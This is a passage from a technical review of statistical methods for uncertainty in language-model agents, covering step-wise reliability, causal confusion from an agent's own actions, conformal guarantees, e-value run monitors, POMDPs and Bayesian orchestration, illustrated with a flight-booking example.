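In the example with correlation 0.5, q₁ is 0.9 and q₂ is 0.855/0.9 = 0.95. The second step succeeds 90% of the time overall, but 95% of the time after a successful first step. Multiplying 0.9 × 0.95 gives the correct 0.855.

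Lin and colleagues connect this with survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machines last. The *hazard* λₜ = 1 − qₜ is the chance of failing at step t given no earlier failure. If the hazard is constant, R = (1 − λ)ᵀ, so reliability decays exponentially with the length of the run. Monitoring an agent during its run would require a hazard that also depends on what the agent has seen so far.

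The hazard also helps interpret results that look like evidence about correlation. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If tasks about four times as long were equivalent to four independent short ones, it should have succeeded on 0.758⁴, or 33%, of them, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. *Beyond pass@1* attributes the shortfall to positive correlation between errors, because an agent that makes one mistake tends to persist in it. Under the no-repair assumption, however, the first mistake already makes the run fail, so persisting in it cannot lower the success rate further. If each part's success rate stayed at 75.8%, positive correlation would raise the result above 33%. The shortfall must therefore mean that later parts of the long tasks were harder even for runs that had gone well so far, or that the parts were harder from the start.

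The average hazard across tasks can fall with each step even if the hazard within every task is constant. Suppose half of all tasks have a hazard of 1% per step and the other half 10%. The average hazard is 5.5% at the first step but only about 2.2% at the 21st, because most of the surviving runs are on easy tasks. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such mixtures can reproduce a whole family of curves that analysts fit to agents' success on tasks of different lengths, so those curves cannot show that an agent gets safer as it proceeds. Repeated runs of the same tasks can help to distinguish an agent that gets safer from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, but only if the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps would be alone. Zhao tested this condition on a synthetic task with two open models. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps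 lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared.

### How wrong the simple product can be

Lin and colleagues also derive how far the product of overall success rates, p₁ × … × p_T, can be from R. They replace the pₜ with the qₜ one at a time, starting from the first step, and add up the changes:

R − ∏ pₜ = Σₖ (q₁ … qₖ₋₁)(qₖ − pₖ)(pₖ₊₁ … p_T), for k from 2 to T.

All the factors around each difference lie between 0 and 1, so the total error is at most the sum of the gaps |qₖ − pₖ|. If ρₖ is the correlation between success at step k and the event that all earlier steps succeeded, and Rₖ₋₁ is the probability of that event, each gap is

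qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) √((1 − Rₖ₋₁)/Rₖ₋₁).

This follows from the definition of covariance, since qₖ − pₖ is the covariance between the two events, divided by Rₖ₋₁. In the two-step example, the gap is 0.5 × 0.3 × √(0.1/0.9) = 0.05, so the error is at most 0.05, close to the actual error of 0.045.

The last square root grows as successful prefixes become rarer, so the bound soon stops being useful. For 20 steps at 0.9 each, Lin and colleagues calculate that the bound passes 1 once the correlation is about 0.13. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so by then the bound excludes nothing. Their calculation sets both pₖ and qₖ to 0.9, which is possible only if the correlation is zero, so the figure is only a rough guide. A consistent version keeps pₖ at 0.9 and ρₖ at 0.13 and computes each qₖ in turn. With this weak correlation, the run succeeds with probability 0.28, more than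 double the 0.12 given by the product. The actual error is 0.16, but the bound is 0.77, so it gives little idea of the size of the effect.

Estimating the qₜ directly avoids the bound but requires a lot of data. With a constant hazard of 10%, only about 135 of 1,000 runs reach step 20 without a failure, and about 15 reach step 41. The standard error of the estimated hazard grows from about 1 percentage point at the first step to 2.6 at step 20 and 7.8 at step 41, nearly as large as the hazard. Lin and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by length, with the number of runs in each group. When few runs reach a step, researchers can restart the agent many times from the same point and count the successes. This works in a simulator, but a real agent cannot return to the point before it bought a non-refundable ticket.

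In practice, an agent multiplies its reported confidences cₜ, which vary from run to run, rather than the overall success rates pₜ. Calibration ensures only that each cₜ averages to pₜ across runs. The variation in cₜ can be useful. Suppose every step succeeds in half of all runs, and in the other half each step succeeds independently with probability 0.8. An agent that always reports 0.9 is calibrated at each step, and its product for two steps is 0.81. An agent that recognises which kind of run it is in reports 1 or 0.8 at each step, and its products of 1 and 0.64 are exactly right for the two kinds of run. They average 0.82, the true overall success rate. The steps were dependent because they shared a cause, the difficulty of the run, and multiplying gave the right answer once the confidences reflected that cause.

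If success at each step goes with success at the earlier ones, the product of the pₜ underestimates the chance that the whole run succeeds. Positive dependence between the outcomes therefore cannot explain why an agent's own product is far too high, as it was in one of Lin and colleagues' experiments. It is more likely that the confidences themselves are too high.

### Repairs and the meaning of a successful step

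All the product results so far depend on Y being the product of the step outcomes, but a real agent's run can succeed even though a step failed, for example when a search times out and the agent tries again. A run can also fail although each step did what the agent intended. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. The renaming worked and the message arrived, so a check of individual tool calls could have passed both.

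The same study covers 95 failed runs. In most of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. A collection of failures leaves out any run that a repair rescued, so this doesn't show that agents rarely repair mistakes.

Lin and colleagues consider an alternative definition, under which a step succeeds only if the run can still achieve its goal afterwards. A timed-out search is then a success as long as the agent can try again, and buying a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day is a failure even if the purchase goes through. The run's outcome then equals the product of the step outcomes by definition, with no assumption about repairs.

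They conclude that this choice removes the problem with multiplying, but it does so only in the second coin example, where the first step's success on heads made the second step's failure inevitable. Under the new definition, the first step never succeeds, so a confidence of 1/2 in it is no longer calibrated. The problem remains in the first example. Both steps still count as successes on heads and failures on tails, so a confidence of 1/2 in each is calibrated, but the product is 1/4 when the run's true probability of success is 1/2. The product is correct only if the second confidence is conditional on the first step having succeeded, which makes it 1. One can also skip the multiplication, since under this definition a run succeeds exactly when its last step does.

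The new definition is also hard to apply while the agent is working. Judging whether a step succeeded requires knowing whether the run can still succeed, which is close to the question the run estimate was supposed to answer. It is easier to observe whether each step met its local goal, but those results together don't determine whether the run succeeds.

Ordinary probability theory can handle repairs without either kind of label. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) models runs as an absorbing Markov chain, a process that moves between a few states with fixed probabilities until it ends in success or failure. Suppose that at each step an agent on track finishes the task with probability 0.10, slips with probability 0.02 and otherwise carries on. After a slip, each further step repairs the mistake with probability 0.5, ruins the run with probability 0.1 and otherwise changes nothing, so five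 slips in six end in a repair. The chance of success s for an agent on track then satisfies

s = 0.10 + 0.88s + 0.02 × (5/6)s,

which gives s ≈ 0.97. Treating every slip as final would give 0.10/0.12, or 0.83. In the paper's controlled tests, chains fitted to half of the runs predicted how often the other half would succeed within a given number of steps, with errors of at most about 0.05.

The simple product therefore fails because step-by-step scores leave out how the steps depend on each other, not because of a limit in probability theory, which can easily represent the shared coin, the conditional survival probabilities and the repairs. Recovering the missing information is a practical problem, and a Markov chain solves it only if its states capture what matters. For example, an agent that has booked the wrong Friday gets the same kind of confirmation as one that has booked the right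 Friday, so a chain built from the visible record would put both in the same state.

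## Formal results on data that depend on the agent's own choices

The visible record of a run contains messages and search results from outside, along with everything the agent wrote and did. An agent that rereads the record can therefore mistake its own guesses for evidence, and statistical guarantees can fail because the agent's choices helped produce the data.

### Mistaking an action for evidence

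*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the mistake with a game. There are two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Someone records which box the expert opened and what was inside for many games, but not what the expert knew beforehand. They then train a model to predict these records.

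The model learns that the expert opens each box half the time, and that the opened box always holds the prize. Both predictions about the expert are correct. Now the model has to play. It has no idea where the prize is, so it imitates the expert by picking a box at random, say box 1. To predict what comes next, it conditions on that choice as it would on anything else in the record. If θ is the box with the prize and a is the box opened, Bayes' rule gives

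P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The model now assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, although the true probability is still ½. If it had picked box 2, it would have assigned probability 1 to that box instead.

The calculation is correct for a box that an informed expert opened, but here the choice came from a random guess. Causal theory marks the difference with the *do-operator*. The expression do(a = 1) means that something unconnected with θ set a to 1. That event has the same probability q wherever the prize is, so q cancels:

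P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½.

Ordinary conditioning treats an action as an observation, while the do-operator treats it as an intervention. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain this with a farmer's sprinkler that runs longer in some seasons than in others. The farmer can learn something about the time of year from seeing how long the sprinkler has run, but not from setting it to run for ten minutes.

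The flight agent could make the same mistake with a note to itself. Suppose its model learned from the records of human travel agents, who could phone the customer. They wrote "customer flies on the 12th" 95% of the time when the customer meant the 12th and 5% of the time when the customer meant the 19th. The flight agent gives the 12th a probability of 0.7 and writes the same note as a guess. If it then conditions on the note, its probability rises to 0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05) = 0.98, well above the earlier booking threshold of 0.8. If it treats the note as an intervention, the probability stays at 0.7 and it should not book.

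Feedback does not always correct the error. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a game with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Their expert knows the best machine and picks it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. If an imitator plays one machine and loses, the loss alone cuts the odds that this machine is the best, relative to any other, to a third. But an imitator that also counts its own choice as evidence, as if it were the expert's, multiplies those odds by six, so playing the machine and losing doubles them.

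Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. Of the three imitators that conditioned on their own choices, one played the same wrong machine 19 times although it paid out only five times, another settled mostly on a different wrong machine, and the third found the best one. All three imitators that treated their choices as interventions were playing the best machine almost exclusively by the last five rounds.

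### When the error cannot arise

The error requires a hidden common cause, which is something the model can't observe that affected both the expert's action and the outcome. If the model observes where the prize is before it acts, conditioning and intervening give the same prediction. They also agree if the expert's choices did not depend on the hidden fact, because P(a | θ) is then the same for every θ and cancels. In other cases, Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be small when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. If a user writes "Friday 12 June", the agent's own note adds no further information.

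An action can also be real evidence of a fact if it causes that fact. An agent that has just bought the last seat on a flight should conclude that the flight is full. So to interpret its own actions correctly, an agent needs some idea of what causes what, as well as a record of which entries it produced.

In the standard theory of control, the agent is outside the probability model, and its actions only select which probabilities apply. Ortega and colleagues point out that this gives the correct update automatically. The problem comes from using a predictor of other people's behaviour as an agent. Language-model agents start out as such predictors, and the people who wrote their training text knew many things they did not write down.

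More records of the same kind would not help, because they would all leave out what the expert knew. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) notes that such records do not determine the right way to act without further assumptions. It proves that an agent can recover the right way to act under strong assumptions, including that the hidden fact stays fixed while the agent acts. Ortega and colleagues propose keeping the expert available during training. The learner acts, the expert says what they would have done in that situation, and the learner is scored on the probability it gave to the expert's choice.

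### Evidence from trained models

Another remedy is to train a model on the results of its own actions. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, using a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. It learned to open a simulated 15-switch padlock from games played by experts who knew the code. The first ten positions of the code were the same in every game, but the last five varied, so the model could only guess them. In its training data, however, the lock always opened after an expert's moves.

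The researchers measured the gap between the model's predictions that the lock would open and the true probabilities, on a scale where zero means no difference. The gap was 1.39 after training on the experts' games. Further training on the model's own attempts, labelled as failures when the code was wrong, reduced it to 0.18, and the model largely stopped predicting that its guesses would work. Its accuracy at finding the code barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because practice could not reveal five random positions.

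Developers also train language models on their own outputs when turning the models into assistants, so Douglas and colleagues expect that training to reduce the error. They left tests on full-scale language models to future work.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on larger models in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked again with the first answer either visible or blanked out. Seeing its own answer gives a model no new information about the city. Yet the confidence of Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, was on average 0.21 too high when the answer was visible and nothing else was added, compared with an average error of 0.001 when the answer was blanked out. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two older OpenAI models, were also more likely to keep their answers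 when they could see them.

This resembles the mistake in the box game, but the cause may be different. A model that confused its own words with an informed writer's would give both the same weight. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by telling Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. The effect disappeared, with Gemma changing the answer 33% of the time when it was visible and 31% when it was hidden. So Gemma did distinguish its own answers from another model's, but gave its own answers extra weight they didn't deserve. They attribute this to a drive for self-consistency. The tests used single questions, so they don't show how a current agent treats its own notes in a long run.

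Related experiments have a model learn from a copy of itself that is given the answers. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model mathematics problems together with their solutions. Its reasoning contained about 9 words such as "wait" or "perhaps" per problem, compared with 183 when it worked without the solutions. Training the original model on 800 correct, confident answers written with the solutions lowered its score on AIME 2024, a competition exam, from 55% to 20%. Training it on 800 correct answers written without the solutions lowered the score only to 51%.

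The trained model had copied the manner of a writer who knew the answer. The problem lies in what the model learned to imitate, and it doesn't show that the model took its own steps as evidence, but the hidden information has the same role as in the box game. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that, under one common training objective, a student without the teacher's information can do no better than match the teacher's average behaviour over everything the teacher might have known. In the box game, that means opening each box half the time. A review of this kind of training, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), concludes that giving the teacher extra information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it sees, and harmful if the student has to assume it.

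### Conformal prediction and exchangeability

Even an agent that interprets its own actions correctly may need a guarantee about how often it will be wrong. *Conformal prediction* provides one by turning a model's predictions into ranges that contain the truth with a chosen probability. The *split* version holds back some cases from training and uses them to measure the model's errors.

Suppose the flight agent uses a model to predict how long a passenger needs to change planes. On nine past trips that the model was not trained on, the change took −4, −1, 0, 3, 5, 8, 11, 15 and 24 minutes longer than predicted. The agent needs an upper limit that holds 80% of the time, so the allowed error rate α is 0.2. For n past trips, the allowance added to the prediction is the kth smallest overrun, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Here k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the allowance is 15 minutes. If the model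 predicts 60 minutes for a new trip, the limit is 75 minutes.

The proof ranks the new trip's unknown overrun together with the other nine. It assumes that the ten trips are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability, as is true of independent draws from a single source. Ignoring ties, the new overrun is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10. It is at most 15 minutes exactly when it is among the eight smallest of the ten, so the limit holds with probability 8/10. The proof does not depend on the model's quality, but the allowance will be larger for a bad model.

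The guarantee is an average over the new trip and the draw of the nine past ones, so it can hold overall even if the limit fails much more often at some airports than at others. Nine past trips are also too few for a limit that holds 95% of the time, because k would be 10 and the method could give no finite limit.

The steps of a run are not exchangeable. A search comes before a booking, and a misread date in the first step affects every later step. Even when each trip is a separate task, the agent's choices can break the guarantee. Suppose changing planes takes over 15 minutes longer than predicted on 10% of trips through ordinary airports and on 60% of trips through crowded hubs. Human staff sent 20% of passengers through hubs, so the 15-minute limit failed on 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20% of their trips, as intended. The agent chooses cheap tickets and sends 70% of passengers through hubs.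 The same limit now fails on 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 60% = 45% of trips, although the delay rates at each type of airport have not changed.

### Correcting for the agent's choices

Even if the agent doesn't know how long the queues are, it knows how its choices differ from the staff's. It uses hubs 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times as often as the staff do, and ordinary airports 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 times as often. Weighting the past trips by these ratios gives an estimated failure rate of 45% for the 15-minute allowance. The agent can therefore tell, before booking any trips, that it needs a larger allowance.

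*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers extended this reweighting to data that depend on earlier choices, first for one round in 2022 and then for many rounds in 2024. Those results give valid ranges for a *policy*, a rule that gives each action a probability, if the policy is fixed in advance. They do not cover an agent that compares many policies and picks one that looks safe, because this selection favours policies whose risk the data happen to underestimate.

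Prinster and colleagues solve this by calibrating the choice of policy. They start with a safe policy π₀, whose risk is known to be acceptable, and a new policy π that may be better but is untested. They cap the new policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's, then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. As β increases, the resulting policy shifts from the safe policy to the new one.

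In the example, the staff's choices are the safe policy and the agent's are the new one. With β = 1, each type of airport gets the smaller of its probabilities under the two policies. For hubs this is 0.2 (from 0.7 and 0.2), and for ordinary airports it is 0.3 (from 0.3 and 0.8). Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 40% hubs and 60% ordinary airports, so the allowance fails on 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30% of trips. If the user accepts a failure rate of 30%, the agent may move no further than this from the staff's choices.

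The method has to estimate these rates from limited data. It starts from the safe policy and raises β until the estimated risk would exceed the user's limit α. To be cautious, the estimate includes an imaginary extra case with the worst possible loss, B, and the largest weight it could have. The expected loss is then at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen β would change, relative to its size, if one data point were replaced. The average is over tasks and over the calibration data. As Prinster and colleagues say, this suits the question of whether to deploy a policy across a population better than the question of whether one particular action is safe.

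The guarantee requires a safe policy to start from and access to the probabilities of the agent's actions, which are not available for many leading language models. Computing the exact weights requires summing over all orderings of the data, so the researchers approximate them. In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a synthetic version of molecular design. Without the method, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the design constraints. The method kept that rate under control, and moderate limits slightly improved the best designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

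The theory also assumes that the mix of tasks stays stable, but within a run the agent's earlier actions determine the situations it meets later. One could treat a whole run as a single action. The probabilities of the environment's responses then cancel, and the run's weight is the product of the ratios at its steps. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the safe one to take each action in a 20-step run, the run's weight is 1.2²⁰, or about 38. A few runs with such large weights could dominate the estimate, so the method would have to stay close to the safe policy.

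### Adjusting after each miss

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about where the data come from. It widens the range after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success. If αₜ is the error rate used to set the range at step t, and mₜ is 1 if the range missed the truth and 0 otherwise, the update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − mₜ).

With a target of α = 0.2 and a step size of γ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.04 and a success raises it by 0.01. When αₜ falls to zero or below, the range includes everything and cannot miss. When it reaches 1, the range is empty and must miss. So αₜ always stays close to the interval from 0 to 1, and adding up the updates over T steps shows that the share of misses differs from α by at most

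(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

If α₁ also starts at 0.2, the bound is 17/T. After 1,000 steps, the share of misses is within 1.7 percentage points of the target, even if the agent's own choices shaped every observation. After 50 steps, the bound is 34 percentage points, which is almost no guarantee. A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the ranges vary more from step to step.

This guarantee holds on average over time, not for any particular step. An agent could meet it by being right about a hundred searches and wrong about the one purchase that mattered. The guarantee also requires the agent to learn the correct answer after every step, but the flight agent may not discover a wrong date until the passenger is at the airport.

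### Monitoring a run at every step

An agent's operator may only want to know when to stop a failing run. But a monitor that checks after every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a checker flags each step independently, with probability 10% in successful runs and 40% in failing runs. A monitor that stops a run at the first flag would stop 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% of successful 20-step runs.

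An *e-value* measures evidence against a hypothesis. It is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Here the hypothesis is that the run will succeed. The monitor starts with M = 1. After each step, it multiplies M by the probability of the checker's result in a failing run divided by the probability of that result in a successful run. A flag multiplies M by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and no flag multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. In a successful run, the average factor is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so M does not grow on average.

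*Ville's inequality* says that the probability of M ever reaching 1/α in a successful run is then at most α. To see why, imagine stopping as soon as M reaches 1/α. If that happened with a probability above α, the average value of M at stopping would be above α × 1/α = 1, which is impossible for a quantity that starts at 1 and has no tendency to grow. For a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the monitor stops the run when M reaches 20:

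| Step | Checker's result | M |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No flag | 0.67 |
| 2 | Flag | 2.7 |
| 3 | Flag | 10.7 |
| 4 | No flag | 7.1 |
| 5 | Flag | 28.4 |

The monitor stops this run after the fifth step. The 5% limit holds however long the run is and however often the monitor checks. It also holds when the steps depend on each other, provided that each factor uses the probability of the new result given the earlier ones.

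The limit applies to successful runs, so it does not mean 95% of alarms are correct. If 90% of all runs succeed, the odds of failure start at 1 to 9. At M = 28.4 they rise to 3.2 to 1, so the run in the table still has a 24% chance of success.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, built such a monitor for language-model agents. In practice, nobody knows the probabilities of a checker's scores in successful and failing runs, so they estimate the ratio from past runs. Ville's inequality does not apply exactly to an estimated ratio, and a variant of the 1/α threshold produced too many false alarms on some datasets in their tests. They therefore record the highest value M reached in each successful past run and choose a threshold that few of these maxima exceed. The false-alarm rate is then at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of past runs.

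This is close to conformal prediction with whole runs in place of single predictions. The steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, as long as the new run comes from the same distribution as the past ones. The guarantee fails if the past runs come from tests that differ from real use, or if a new version of the agent behaves differently. With the researchers' usual settings, the method needs at least 116 successful runs to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. With fewer, it sets an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm. They found that a few hundred past runs were enough for good results.

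On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, Sadhuka and colleagues allowed a false-alarm rate of 40%. Their monitor caught 78% of failing runs and wrongly stopped 31% of successful ones. Stopping whenever the checker's raw score fell below 0.4 caught 84% of failing runs but wrongly stopped 60% of successful ones. Recalibrating the checker's scores did not reliably keep false alarms within the limit. Calibration concerns how many runs with a given score succeed, while the false-alarm rate depends on how many successful runs get a low score at any step. A 40% limit would be too loose for many uses, and a stricter one catches fewer failures.

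No choice of threshold can make up for a checker that can't tell a failed run from a successful one. If an agent books the wrong Friday but its steps look just like those of a correct booking, M will usually shrink, as it does in a successful run, and an alarm is unlikely. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but it doesn't limit how often errors are missed.

Conformal policy control and E-valuator were both on the programme of *Statistical Frameworks for Uncertainty in Agentic Systems* (2026), a July workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. The topics in its call for papers included guarantees for workflows with several stages or agents. If each of ten stages is separately guaranteed to fail at most 5% of the time, half of all runs could still fail. Calibrating on complete runs avoids this problem, but replacing a single agent or tool can change how the whole system behaves, and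 the operator then needs a new set of runs.

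## How much sequential Bayesian decision theory already covers

Sequential Bayesian decision theory addresses whether an agent should search, ask, book or give up, and much of the case against a new theory rests on it. A guarantee can limit how often the agent goes wrong, but it doesn't determine which of these actions the agent should take.

### Acting on a hidden state

The standard model is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) took it from operations research and applied it to problems in AI, such as a robot finding its way around an office building where many corridors look alike. A POMDP has sets of possible world states, actions and observations. The agent sees the observations but never the state. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the world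 from state s to state s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of then observing o. R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for action a in state s.

The agent therefore keeps a *belief state* b, which gives the probability of each state in view of everything that has happened so far. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, and multiplying by O gives more weight to states in which the observation was more likely. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. This update treats the agent's action as an intervention, which avoids the mistake in the game with the two boxes. If T and O are correct, the belief state contains everything in the history that could help the agent choose well.

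When an agent books a flight, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) can include both the date the user wants and the date on the ticket in its state. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to the user wanting the 12th, and books that date. The airline sends the same confirmation whether or not the user wanted the 12th, so after it arrives the agent still assigns a probability of 0.3 to the ticket being wrong. The POMDP represents the right and wrong tickets as different states, while a Markov chain built from the visible record does not.

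The model does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that most actions do both. A robot that stops to ask for directions loses time, and a robot that moves forward and hits a wall learns that it is in a dead end. Likewise, an agent that tries to pay for a flight finds out whether the card works.

### The five sources in one model

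A POMDP can represent each of the five sources of uncertainty that Lin and colleagues list. The hidden state includes the intended meaning of an ambiguous request, a missing fact, and the failure rate of an unfamiliar tool. The observation function O models the tool's individual errors.

Sequential Bayesian decision theory already covers uncertainty that accumulates over many steps, because the agent's belief carries over from each step to the next. Messages from other agents are ordinary observations, and a hidden variable can represent an error that two agents share.

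Lin and colleagues also draw the parallel with POMDPs, but they don't think the methods transfer directly. Classical methods usually assume that the transition function T and the observation function O are known, while a language-model agent has no explicit model of how a website or a user will respond. Its actions are free text, which is harder to plan over than a short list of moves. The agent may also be unsure of its own reasoning, and the usual formulation has no term for that uncertainty.

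The doubt about reasoning could be a gap in the theory. Not knowing the transition model T and the observation model O is a serious practical problem, but a new theory would have the same problem.

### The price of a question

Suppose the flight agent again gives the 12th a probability of 0.7 and the 19th 0.3. A correct booking has a utility of 20, a wrong one −100, and declining the task 0. Asking the user reduces utility by 2. Booking the 12th at once has an expected utility of 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −16, so declining is better. If the agent first asks a user who always answers correctly, its expected utility is 20 − 2 = 18.

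Now suppose the user answers correctly only 90% of the time, perhaps because they misread the calendar. The probability that they mean the 12th and say so is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the probability that they mean the 19th but say the 12th is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Booking when they answer "the 12th" therefore contributes 0.63 × 20 − 0.03 × 100 = 9.6 to the expected utility.

If the user says "the 19th", the agent should combine that answer with its earlier belief. The probability of the 19th is then 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07) = 0.79, but at these stakes booking is worthwhile only above 100/120 = 0.83, so the agent should decline to book. Declining adds nothing, so the total is 9.6 − 2 = 7.6. An agent that always booked the date the user named would get 6.

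The *value of information* is the rise in expected utility from learning something before acting, not counting any utility lost in learning it. Without asking, the agent's best option is to decline, for a utility of 0. A reliable answer is therefore worth 20, and an answer that is right 90% of the time is worth 9.6. The agent should ask whenever asking lowers utility by less than the answer is worth. If asking lowers utility by 2, a single question is worthwhile as long as the user is right more than about 73% of the time.

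The agent could also ask twice and book only if the answers agree. If the user's two errors are independent, this raises the expected utility from 7.6 to 11.2. But a user who has misread the calendar will probably repeat the mistake. If the second answer always matches the first, it adds no information, and asking again just lowers the expected utility by 2.

Kaelbling and colleagues work through a problem in which an agent stands in front of two doors. Opening one brings a reward of 10, but opening the other, which has a tiger behind it, brings a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. An agent that starts with no idea where the tiger is should listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the agent should wait for a margin of five. These margins correspond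 to probabilities of about 0.97 and 0.96 that the tiger is on the side where the agent heard it more often.

### Whether language models update as Bayesians

Some part of the agent has to do the Bayesian updating, and the language model is the obvious candidate because it reads the history before each action. The evidence so far suggests that it updates unreliably.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested for the *martingale property*, which any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information. Suppose a learner starts out considering every bias of a coin equally likely, then sees 7 heads in 10 tosses. Its probability of heads on the next toss is 8/12, or 2/3. If it first imagines one more toss, it imagines heads with probability 2/3 and moves to 9/13, or tails with probability 1/3 and moves to 8/13.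 The average is still 2/3, as the martingale property requires, because an imagined toss contains no information about the coin. If a model lacks this property, its predictions shift on average just because it generates more text, which Falck and colleagues call "introspective hallucinations".

One study gave language models 50 outcomes from a simulated biased coin and had them continue the sequence. Over 25 further outcomes, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 outcomes, more models fell outside that range. All the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed when the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve. On a small invented medical task, the study tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and both departed from the Bayesian reference. The study also tracked uncertainty in four models, and in two of them it shrank more slowly with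 new data than it should have.

Those models are now old and the data were artificial, but later studies found similar results. Jiang and Efroni (2026), in *BayesBench*, gave seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters evidence over several turns. Larger models inferred the hidden quantity better and sometimes matched the exact Bayesian answer, but better inference did not reliably improve their predictions of what would happen next. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that the order of evidence in simulated trials affected how often models convicted, even when they were instructed to update as Bayesians.

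Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, likewise found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context. They also concluded that current models could already make complex updates with suitable tools. An agent may therefore be able to follow the theory by using a tool for the arithmetic, even if its language model can't follow it alone.

### A Bayesian layer above the models

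*Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving the language models as they are and requiring only that the layer directing models and tools behave consistently with Bayesian reasoning. This layer would hold beliefs about a few things that matter to the task, such as whether the code works or which tool to trust, and would treat everything the models write as evidence about those things.

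Sequential Bayesian decision theory is hard to apply directly to agents built on large language models. One reason is that maintaining a full probability distribution over the model's parameters takes too much computation. Another is that a model can assign a probability close to 1 to its next word while the system's estimate of whether the task will succeed is still very uncertain.

Their main example is a system that writes a Python function. One agent drafts code, another retrieves examples, a checker looks for dangerous passages, and a test runner checks whether the code works. Y is 1 if the code would pass all the tests and 0 if not, and rₜ(y) is the controller's probability that Y = y after t messages. When agent i sends message zₜ, the controller updates by

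rₜ(y) ∝ rₜ₋₁(y) × [pᵢ(zₜ | y)]^αᵢ.

Here pᵢ(zₜ | y) is the probability that agent i would send this message if the outcome were y, which the controller estimates from past tasks. The exponent αᵢ sets how much the message counts. With αᵢ = 1, the formula is Bayes' rule for messages that are independent once Y is fixed, and a smaller exponent gives the message less weight.

Suppose the controller starts with a probability of 0.5 that the code works, and the checker gives no warning for 90% of working code and 40% of faulty code. If the checker gives no warning, the odds that the code works rise by a factor of 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, which brings the probability to 0.69. If the controller runs the same checker again, gets the same result and counts it as new evidence, the probability rises to 0.84. But if the checker always gives the same verdict on the same code, the second run adds no evidence. Raising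 each result's likelihood ratio to the power ½ makes the two results count as one, and the probability stays at 0.69. The same exponent would discard half the evidence from two independent checkers, so choosing it correctly requires knowing how closely the sources are related.

The controller calls another agent only if the expected value of the message exceeds its cost. It also adjusts the exponents over time, giving more weight to agents with a lower total prediction error on past tasks. But the total grows with every task, so an agent consulted a hundred times gets less weight than an equally good one consulted ten times. Using the average error would fix this flaw.

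Papamarkou and colleagues list seven properties that such a layer should have:

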